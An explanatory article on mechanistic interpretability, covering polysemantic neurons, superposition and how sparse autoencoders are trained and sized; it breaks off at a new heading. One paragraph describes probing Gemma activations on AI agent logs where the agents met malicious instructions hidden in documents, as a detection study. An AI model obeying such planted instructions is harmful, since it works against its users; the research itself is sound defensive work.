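# Learning single-concept features from transformer layers and using them to predict model behaviour

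## What a feature is, and why single neurons mix concepts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers. These numbers result from training, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Researchers in the field of *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what they represent. One of their main methods is to rewrite each list as a sum of a few *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of all possible lists, and researchers hope that each one represents a single concept, such as Korean text or the name of a city. They find these directions with sparse dictionary methods, mainly a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder.

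Someone who knows which features are active inside a model, and how each one affects the output, might be able to predict how the model will behave on an untested prompt. These features have to be learned because neurons, the most obvious units in the network, often don't seem to stand for one thing each.

### How a transformer computes the next token

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part processes each token's vector separately.

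Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out the picture that much of the field now uses: one running vector per token, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. For a vector h entering a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

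A token's vector at any depth is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so it makes sense to ask what one part of the model contributed. Attention computes its contribution from the vectors of other tokens as well as the token's own.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of the MLP:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

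The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a much longer row of numbers. The function σ then acts on each number separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W₂ maps the row back to the size of the residual stream. Each number in the long row is a *neuron*. A neuron fires when the incoming vector matches its weights in W₁, and it then adds its own fixed vector, a column of W₂, scaled by how strongly it fired. An *activation* is any vector that a model computes at one layer for one token, whether in the residual stream or in the row of neurons.

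After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies that token's odds by e, about 2.7. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

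### Neurons that respond to several things

The best-known neuron that mixes concepts is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Chris Olah and colleagues described in *Zoom In* (2020). Neurons in language models also mix concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

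Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and a neuron that responds to one concept *monosemantic*. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if it fires strongly for two distinct concepts and interfering with it changes the model's behaviour for both. The second condition excludes neurons whose firing for one of the concepts has no effect on the rest of the network.

The word "distinct" is also imprecise. A neuron that fires on "bank" in both its senses may be tracking two concepts or one string of letters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) points out that how a neuron is labelled can depend on what the researcher counts as a single concept. Still, for the neuron that fires on HTTP requests and Korean, it's hard to think of a description that covers both but excludes most other text. When that neuron fires, we learn that the input is one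 of several very different things, which is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do next.

### Directions instead of neurons

If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual replacement is a direction. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents a concept by a direction in activation space, and the activation for a token is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present:

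activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a fixed direction and each a is a number measuring how strongly that feature is present on this token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the idea into two claims: that activations break down into parts a person can understand independently, and that those parts are directions. Its standard illustration predates transformers. In some models that give each word a vector, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

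A neuron is also a direction, one that points along a single axis. In an MLP layer, ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, so the axes are special and there is some pressure during training for concepts to line up with them. The residual stream has no such operation, so rotating every vector there, and rotating the weights that read and write them to match, would change the axes completely but leave the model's outputs identical. Elhage and colleagues say that a space with special axes, like the MLP layer's, has a *privileged basis*, and they use the word "neuron" only for such spaces.

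Three simple tools use directions in the activations. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to find a direction that separates, say, true statements from false ones. *Ablation* means removing a feature's or neuron's contribution to see how the output changes. *Steering* means adding or strengthening a direction in the activations to push the output a certain way.

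Much of the evidence for the hypothesis is that these tools often work. Barez and colleagues accept a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, and list evidence against a strong version, in which all of them are. For example, some models represent the days of the week as a ring, which a single direction can't capture. Hewitt (2026) goes further in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. If features are directions, adding more of a direction should strengthen its concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts. Hewitt found one steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

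How much this counts against features depends on whether such vectors resemble anything the model uses by itself. Hewitt optimised them to produce the odd result, so they could be artefacts of the search. Hewitt anticipates this objection and asks anyone who raises it to define "natural" precisely, but nobody has given a definition that is generally accepted. Many directions may still behave linearly over the range a model normally uses, but the experiments make it risky to assume this of any particular direction without testing it.

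### How many directions fit

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. A language model presumably tracks far more concepts than that. Under the *superposition hypothesis*, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which causes little interference because few features are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed how this could work by training tiny networks to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners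 of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. To read off how strongly a feature is present, take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. With five directions of length 1 and active features at strength 1, the readings come out like this:

| Features really active | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
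| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, features 2 and 5 seem slightly present though they aren't. This false signal is called *interference*. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves the first row with 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for everything else, which is right apart from the strength. The second row also comes out right. The third is badly wrong, because features 1 and 3 vanish and feature 2, which is absent, shows up at 0.31.

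So the scheme fails only for certain combinations of active features, and sparsity makes combinations rare. If each of the five features is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of cases. This falls to roughly one case in a thousand if each is active 1% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. For a network without a ReLU, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) behaves like

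L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is how much that feature matters. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second grows as their directions overlap. In a purely linear network the second sum always cancels the gain, and it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. A ReLU changes the balance. When only one feature is active, any overlap that produces a negative reading costs nothing, because the ReLU sets it to zero, and a small negative offset such as the 0.31 above deals with slight positive overlaps as well.

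Two dimensions also leave very little room for separate directions. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap (cosine) of about 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon.

If a network does this, it will have polysemantic neurons, because with more feature directions than axes, each axis has to represent part of several features. But these were toy networks with synthetic data, and the researchers chose the features and how rarely each appeared. Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear how much of this applies to real models.

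### Mixing that pays without superposition

The argument from superposition to polysemantic neurons doesn't run backwards. Bricken and colleagues show why with an example small enough to work by hand.

Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The loss is the cross-entropy used to train language models, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Without the neuron, the model can do no better than give each of the four tokens a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

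Suppose the neuron fires only on A, which makes it perfectly monosemantic. When A is present, the model predicts the right token with certainty and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the model has to divide its probability evenly among three tokens, so the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82.

If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, the model gives probability 1/2 to each of two tokens when it's on, and to each of the other two when it's off. The loss is always ln 2, about 0.69, so this polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss than one that fires on a single feature. Splitting the cases in half gives the model more information than singling one out, even though the features in each half have nothing in common.

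A single on-off neuron is an extreme case that would prove little about real models on its own, but Bricken and colleagues came to it after experiments on transformers. They had hoped to avoid polysemantic neurons by training transformers whose neurons fire so rarely that superposition can't occur, down to one active neuron at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic even without superposition. The team concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to finding features in models that were already trained. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, who also found polysemantic neurons in networks with at least as many neurons as features.

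Researchers disagree about whether superposition is common in large language models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see "ample evidence" for it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it only in the residual stream. The success of sparse dictionaries can't settle the question because, as Barez and colleagues note, they can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

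### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The mathematics for separating such features was developed before transformers existed. In the early 1960s the neuroscientist Horace Barlow suggested that brains represent what they sense with only a few active units at a time. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied this idea to photographs. They looked for a set of basic image patches that could rebuild any small piece of a natural scene by adding together just a few of them. The patches they found looked a lot like the edges and bars that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to, although nothing in the method specified edges.

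This is *sparse coding*, or sparse dictionary learning. Given many vectors h, the task is to find a *dictionary* D, a matrix whose columns are the basic directions, and for each h a code z, such that h ≈ Dz and z is almost entirely zeros. The dictionary usually has more columns than h has numbers, so without the sparsity requirement, infinitely many codes would rebuild the same h. Sparsity makes it possible to single one out, and a network in superposition would also need sparsity. The toy models therefore gave a reason to try sparse coding on a model's activations instead of photographs, with the columns of D as candidate features.

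*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested dictionary learning as one possible approach in 2022. Lee Sharkey and colleagues published an interim report on sparse autoencoders that same year. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues followed with a fuller paper in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues, who credit both, published theirs that October. A sparse autoencoder is a rather weak way to do sparse coding. Classic methods search separately for the best code for each vector, whereas the autoencoder computes the code in one step with a small network. Bricken and colleagues preferred it because it can handle billions of examples and has about the same power as the MLP layers it describes. A more powerful method might find structure in the activations that the model cannot use, and such features would help little in predicting what the model will do.

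### Three things one might predict

"Predicting what a model will do" can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

The easiest target to predict is the next token on a prompt that someone already has, because running the model gives the exact probabilities. Features aren't needed for this prediction, but they can help explain the result. We can identify which features raised the chosen token's logit and measure how that logit changes when we ablate them.

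The next target is behaviour on new prompts. A forecaster who has studied a model on some inputs must predict, before running it on others, how it will behave, such as whether it will refuse a certain kind of request or agree with a user who is mistaken. To be useful here, the features have to keep their meaning on text unlike the text they came from. Forecasts based on features also have to be compared with those anyone can make by reading the model's earlier answers and assuming it will keep behaving the same way.

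The last target is behaviour after *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little more, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour that the examples don't cover. The forecaster has the old model and the new training data, and must predict what the fine-tuned model will do before it exists. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a direction that represented one concept beforehand may represent something slightly different afterwards, or the new model may not use it.

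## Training a sparse autoencoder on a layer

Predicting a model's behaviour from its features first requires a dictionary of those features. To make one, a researcher chooses a place in the model and records the activations there while the model processes a large amount of text. The researcher then sets how many features to learn and how many can be active at once, and trains a small network, the sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations within that limit. The language model's weights stay fixed. Each choice affects which features the autoencoder learns, so two dictionaries for the same layer can describe it quite differently.

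### Choosing the site and the depth

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained at one of three sites in a transformer layer: the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream after both have added their updates. An autoencoder trained on either output describes what that component contributed, while one trained on the residual stream describes the running total. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders at all three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

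Most teams don't have the compute to train on every layer, so they have to guess which one will be useful. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only one layer and trained on the activations of its MLP neurons. Anthropic later moved on to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on the residual stream halfway through that model. The residual vector is shorter than the vector of MLP activations, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. Several layers may also each write part of one feature, which is a problem when training on a single component. They hoped to avoid it by using the residual stream, which adds those parts together.

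Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used deeper layers, five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. These are reasonable guesses, but neither team showed that its depth was best for predicting behaviour.

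### Collecting and normalising activations

Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these so that every training batch mixed unrelated passages. They trained the autoencoder for a million steps on 8,192 activations each, just over 8 billion in total, and used no activation twice. Repeating data made the results worse, and training on more data made the features look "sharper" to the researchers.

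The training text should resemble the text the model will process in use. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took real users' prompts from public datasets and had the models write responses. They then continued training the dictionaries they had trained for the base models on these conversations, which was faster than training new ones from scratch.

Activations also need rescaling, because their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and a sparsity setting that works at one scale fails at another. Templeton et al. and McDougall et al. multiply all the activations at a site by one fixed number, so that their average squared length has a standard value. Gao et al. instead subtract the mean of each activation's entries and then rescale the activation to length 1, which removes any information in its length.

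A few activations are enormous, most often those for the first token of a text. An activation 100 times longer than usual can contribute 10,000 times as much squared error, so a handful of them can dominate training. The Qwen team at Alibaba filters them out in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for the Qwen models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Qwen team doesn't give its exact cut-off, and that the main open dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models leave out start, end and padding tokens. Activations at the start token are unlike any that a dictionary filtered this way was trained on, so the features it reports for that token are unreliable.

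### The decomposition and the loss

The autoencoder uses the same weighted sum of directions as the linear representation hypothesis, plus an offset b that all activations share:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The feature activations fᵢ are never negative. An *encoder* computes them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Each row of the matrix Wₑ is a detector for one feature. The encoder takes its dot product with the centred activation, adds that feature's offset from bₑ, and applies ReLU. A *decoder*, whose columns are the directions dᵢ, then adds up the active features to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the detectors, directions and offsets to reduce the loss

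L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the feature activations (the sum of their sizes) times a number λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. What the researcher wants to limit is L0, the number of active features, but a count changes in whole steps and so provides no gradient for training to follow. The L1 norm is a smooth substitute.

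A feature's detector and its direction can differ. Bricken and colleagues found that when two features have similar directions, their detectors tilt away from each other, which helps the encoder tell the features apart. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's detector and its direction was only 0.5.

The directions are normally given a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could double the length of every direction and halve every feature activation, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would shrink the penalty towards zero without making the activations any sparser. Templeton and colleagues instead prevent this by multiplying each feature activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

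### A small example, and shrinkage

Take a space with two dimensions, no offset, and a dictionary with three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The activation to explain is (3, 4). Two different codes rebuild it perfectly:

- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with an L1 norm of 7
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with an L1 norm of 5

The squared error is zero in both cases, so the penalty decides, and the single feature is cheaper.

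The loss doesn't actually reach its minimum at 5, though. With λ = 1 and only the third feature active at strength f, it is

L = (5 − f)² + f

The derivative of the loss is −2(5 − f) + 1, which is zero at f = 4.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, compared with 5 for the perfect reconstruction. Lowering the feature activation from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error and removes 0.5 from the penalty. This systematic underestimate of the activation is called *shrinkage*.

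For one feature with a direction of length 1, the reduction is always λ/2, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. In an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, λ is 1, so a feature with a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.5. A feature with a true strength of 0.5 or less would come out as 0. Scaling the activations back up afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because the penalty may also have led training to the wrong directions.

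A dictionary can also merge two independent concepts into one feature. In the example, suppose (1, 0) stands for "written in French" and (0, 1) for "about cooking", and the model treats these as independent. If French recipes are common in the training text, the dictionary can lower its loss by learning (0.6, 0.8) as a single feature for French recipes, because the loss penalizes one active feature less than two. The reconstruction is excellent, but the dictionary doesn't capture the model's separate representations of the two concepts. Researchers have seen this in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list its extent in real models as an open problem.

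This loss also doesn't measure how the activation affects the rest of the model. A direction that accounts for very little of an activation's length may still have a large effect on the output, but leaving it out barely raises the loss, so training may miss it. For a few of their dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage that runs the language model on the reconstructed activations and penalises changes in its next-token probabilities. This should help when the goal is to predict the output.

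### Dead features

During training, some features stop activating on any input. The encoder's ReLU outputs zero for them every time, so no gradient reaches them and they can't recover. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as *dead* if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their 1-million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million-feature one and 65% in the 34-million-feature one, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

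Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by *resampling* them. At four points in training, they identified every feature that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. This favoured the activations that the autoencoder reconstructed worst. They rescaled the drawn activation to length 1 and used it as the feature's new direction. They pointed the feature's detector the same way but gave it only a fifth of the usual length, so that the revived feature would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others. They also reset the optimiser's running averages for the weights they had changed. Resampling produced more readable features than leaving dead features alone, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training failed if they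 resampled too often.

Gao and colleagues found a smoother fix. They start training with each detector equal to its direction, and they add an auxiliary loss that measures how well some of the dead features can rebuild the part of the activation that the live features missed. This gives dead features a gradient again. In their tests, up to 90% of features died without such measures, but only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million trained with both. The Qwen team uses the same auxiliary loss with a weight of 1/32 and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries.

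A dictionary with few dead features can still be poor. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that fired roughly once in 10 million tokens, and almost none of them were interpretable. Nanda's replication had no dead features, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features shared the same detector, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Nanda could not work out what their shared direction meant.

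### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage because it affects both whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced *gated SAEs*, which compute these separately. One part of the encoder, the gate, selects the active features, and the other estimates their strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate's yes-or-no output has no useful gradient, the penalty acts on the numbers that feed into it, and an extra loss term penalizes poor reconstruction from those numbers. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction. Each training step takes 50% more computation, and the researcher still has to find a good λ by trial and error. In a small blind comparison, human raters found the features about as interpretable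 as those from ungated SAEs, so the gain was mainly in accuracy.

To save parameters, the two parts of the gated encoder share their detectors, up to a scaling factor for each feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the result is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function, *JumpReLU*, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Suppose the raw readings for three features are 0.4, 1.2 and 5, and the first is only interference:

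| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5 |
| ReLU after subtracting 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 5 |

Both rules remove the interference, but ReLU also takes 1 off the features that are really there.

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and penalise L0 directly. Neither the threshold nor the count has an ordinary gradient, so training estimates one from the readings that fall close to the threshold. The width of the band that counts as "close" is an additional setting. McDougall and colleagues used 0.001 everywhere. They also replaced the plain penalty with one that aims for a target number of active features L*:

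λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)²

A researcher can therefore specify the number of active features, such as 50, instead of searching for the λ that produces it. The same method can also penalise individual features that fire too often, and the team used this penalty to eliminate every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

*TopK SAEs* are simpler. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so L0 is k by construction. There is no penalty, so there is no λ and no shrinkage. In the (3, 4) example, if k = 1 and the detectors equal the directions, the encoder gets readings of 3, 4 and 5 and keeps only the 5, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. They also found that it did about as well as Gated SAEs.

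The drawback of TopK is that every token gets k features, whether it is a comma or a technical term. *BatchTopK* sets the limit for a whole batch instead. With k = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest feature activations across the batch, so some tokens get more features than others. The finished dictionary has to work on single tokens, so training also keeps a running estimate of the cut-off, which is then used as a fixed threshold after training.

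Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, object that a threshold doesn't measure how complicated an input is, since several high readings may be redundant. They train a small extra network to choose k for each input, with a penalty if the average k exceeds a set limit. Choosing the top k has no gradient either, so during most of training SoftSAE multiplies each feature by a weight between 0 and 1. The autoencoder could then pass information through features with tiny non-zero weights, so the last phase of training switches to a strict cut-off. On one Nvidia GH200 chip, a SoftSAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5 hours for the simpler types. The extra time makes very large dictionaries less practical to train.

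*Matryoshka SAEs* nest one or more smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, and each dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. A small dictionary has too few features to cover narrow concepts, so its features tend to be general, and the larger dictionaries add detail. This is meant to reduce *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already includes its direction. The researcher has to choose the number and size of the dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues combined this kind of training with JumpReLU.

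All these types treat each token separately, although topics and tasks last for many tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature a running state h, which the decoder uses in place of the feature activation:

h(now) = p · h(previous token) + (1 − p) · a(now)

Here a is the feature activation from a BatchTopK encoder, and p is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each feature. The effect of one activation halves in about seven tokens if p is 0.9, and in about 69 tokens if p is 0.99.

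Most features were fast. The slowest 1% were harder to explain from short pieces of text, but they tracked the subject of a passage. In one test, Luo and colleagues recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on logs of AI agents, some of which had come across malicious instructions hidden in a document. They trained linear probes at the end of the document and tested them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and on ordinary SAEs fell towards chance, while probes on slow features performed better. Gemma had not produced the logs itself, so the test gives little evidence about whether such features influence an agent's own actions. Overall reconstruction was as good as BatchTopK's, though the running state makes more than the nominal limit of 20 features non-zero on each token.

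The choice between these types affects which concepts an autoencoder can isolate, as well as its efficiency. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each encoder can only isolate concepts arranged in a certain way. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. TopK features compete with each other, which allows more complicated boundaries, but the fixed k suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. The days of the week, for example, lie on a ring, so they need more dimensions than a concept with a single direction. In synthetic data and in real activations, the standard types missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and an encoder designed for such concepts found them. A model may therefore still represent a concept that is missing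 from one dictionary.

McDougall and colleagues say they are now more excited about using dictionaries on real problems than about new architectures. These views are compatible. Until someone knows how concepts are arranged in a given layer, nobody can pick the ideal encoder for it in advance, and testing a second type takes less work than inventing another.

### How many features should be active

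Reconstruction error alone is a poor basis for choosing L0, because it nearly always falls as L0 rises. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured two dictionaries of about 16,000 features for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The one with 38 active features per token left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and the one with 76 left 18.6%. When L0 gets close to the number of dimensions, almost any set of directions can rebuild an activation. A dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild every activation perfectly with one feature each by storing all the activations, but it would contain no information about what they have in common.

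Stępień and colleagues compared four types at several target values of L0, using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 16,384 features. Each cell gives the share of variance explained, followed by the absorption score, where lower is better:

| Target L0 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.8%, 0.255 | 83.1%, 0.317 | 81.8%, 0.105 | 82.1%, 0.299 |
| 40 | 85.7%, 0.275 | 85.7%, 0.267 | 84.5%, 0.056 | 84.6%, 0.226 |
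| 80 | 88.2%, 0.159 | 88.2%, 0.116 | 86.9%, 0.015 | 87.4%, 0.093 |

At an L0 of 20, absorption is a serious problem for every type except Matryoshka. When so few features can be active, a dictionary can use one fewer by representing a general concept through a more specific feature. Raising L0 from 20 to 80 reduces absorption for all types. Matryoshka does best in each row, but explains about one percentage point less variance. Stępień and colleagues report that SoftSAE has the advantage at higher L0.

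Too high an L0 causes different problems. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream, and when Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active features, many features fired on a large share of all tokens and the dictionary became worse at recovering known concepts. Between the extremes, raising L0 made features harder to explain by a short pattern of tokens, but single features matched known concepts better and removing one affected fewer output tokens. In Gemma 3 1B, by contrast, McDougall and colleagues saw no significant effect of L0 on how interpretable the features were.

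There is no single correct number of active features per token. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had up to 300, and recent releases mostly offer between 10 and 150. Someone who wants to predict a particular behaviour can try dictionaries with different numbers and keep the one that works best on held-out examples.

### How large a dictionary, and at what cost

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and still found new and rarer features in the largest ones. Templeton and colleagues found that in Claude 3 Sonnet, the less often a concept appears in text, the larger a dictionary tends to need to be before the concept gets its own feature. Forecasters therefore need a large dictionary most when they want to predict rare behaviour. Increasing the size also causes *feature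 splitting*, in which one feature of a small dictionary appears as several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of GPT-4's dictionaries, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. With n features, k of them active, and natural logarithms:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

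Putting in some typical values gives:

| | n = 131,072 | n = 16.8 million | Floor (no limit on n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| k = 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

A dictionary 128 times larger removes between a quarter and a third of the error. According to the formula, some error would remain however many features were added, because the second term doesn't depend on n. Gao and colleagues had not expected this floor, and suggest that activations may contain noise or some other structure that a sparse sum of directions can't express. The formula is fitted to the dictionaries they trained, and the floor is an extrapolation well beyond them.

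Autoencoders with more features also need more training data. In one set of experiments, doubling the number of features meant using about 1.5 times as many tokens before the error stopped falling. Since computation is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, fully training an autoencoder with twice as many features takes about three times as much computation. Autoencoders trained on larger language models also need more features to reach the same error.

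Bricken and colleagues worried in 2023 that training a dictionary might cost more than training the language model. A dictionary with 100 features for every neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons has a million features. Each feature has 10,000 numbers for its detector and 10,000 for its direction, so the dictionary has 20 billion parameters. Work the following year showed that dictionaries for commercial models were at least feasible. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features and explained at least 65% of the variance. The largest for GPT-4 had 16 million features, and OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens. Each covered a single layer, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the cost of training them.

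### Open dictionaries

Few researchers outside large companies could pay for a full set of dictionaries, which was the reason Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) gave for releasing *Gemma Scope*. It covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Other teams followed, and most outside research can now start from finished dictionaries. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds its own set for the chat versions of Qwen3 and compares it with the main alternatives:

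| Release | Language models | Sites | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Company's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Company's own |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Company's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat models | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

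Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) has the widest choice of trained dictionaries. It covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with target L0 values of 10 and 100. Four layers of each model have more options, with up to a million features for the residual stream and L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. The release also includes *transcoders*, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and *crosscoders*, which cover several layers at once.

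Qwen-Scope covers seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. All its dictionaries are TopK, with 32,000 to 128,000 features and k set to 50 or 100. They are much smaller than the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet, but there is one for each layer. A dictionary of 65,536 features for Qwen3 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, has about 540 million parameters. The dictionaries for all 36 layers have about 19 billion in total, more than twice as many as the model itself.

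Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* argues that chat models are closer to what people use, and that public training text makes a dictionary easier to reproduce. A base model's dictionary may still be a good starting point for a chat model. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results at Google DeepMind in which most features carried over to the chat version after a little more training. Anyone who applies a base model's dictionary to an assistant without that extra training should first check the reconstruction error on real conversations.

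## Checking what the dictionary has recovered

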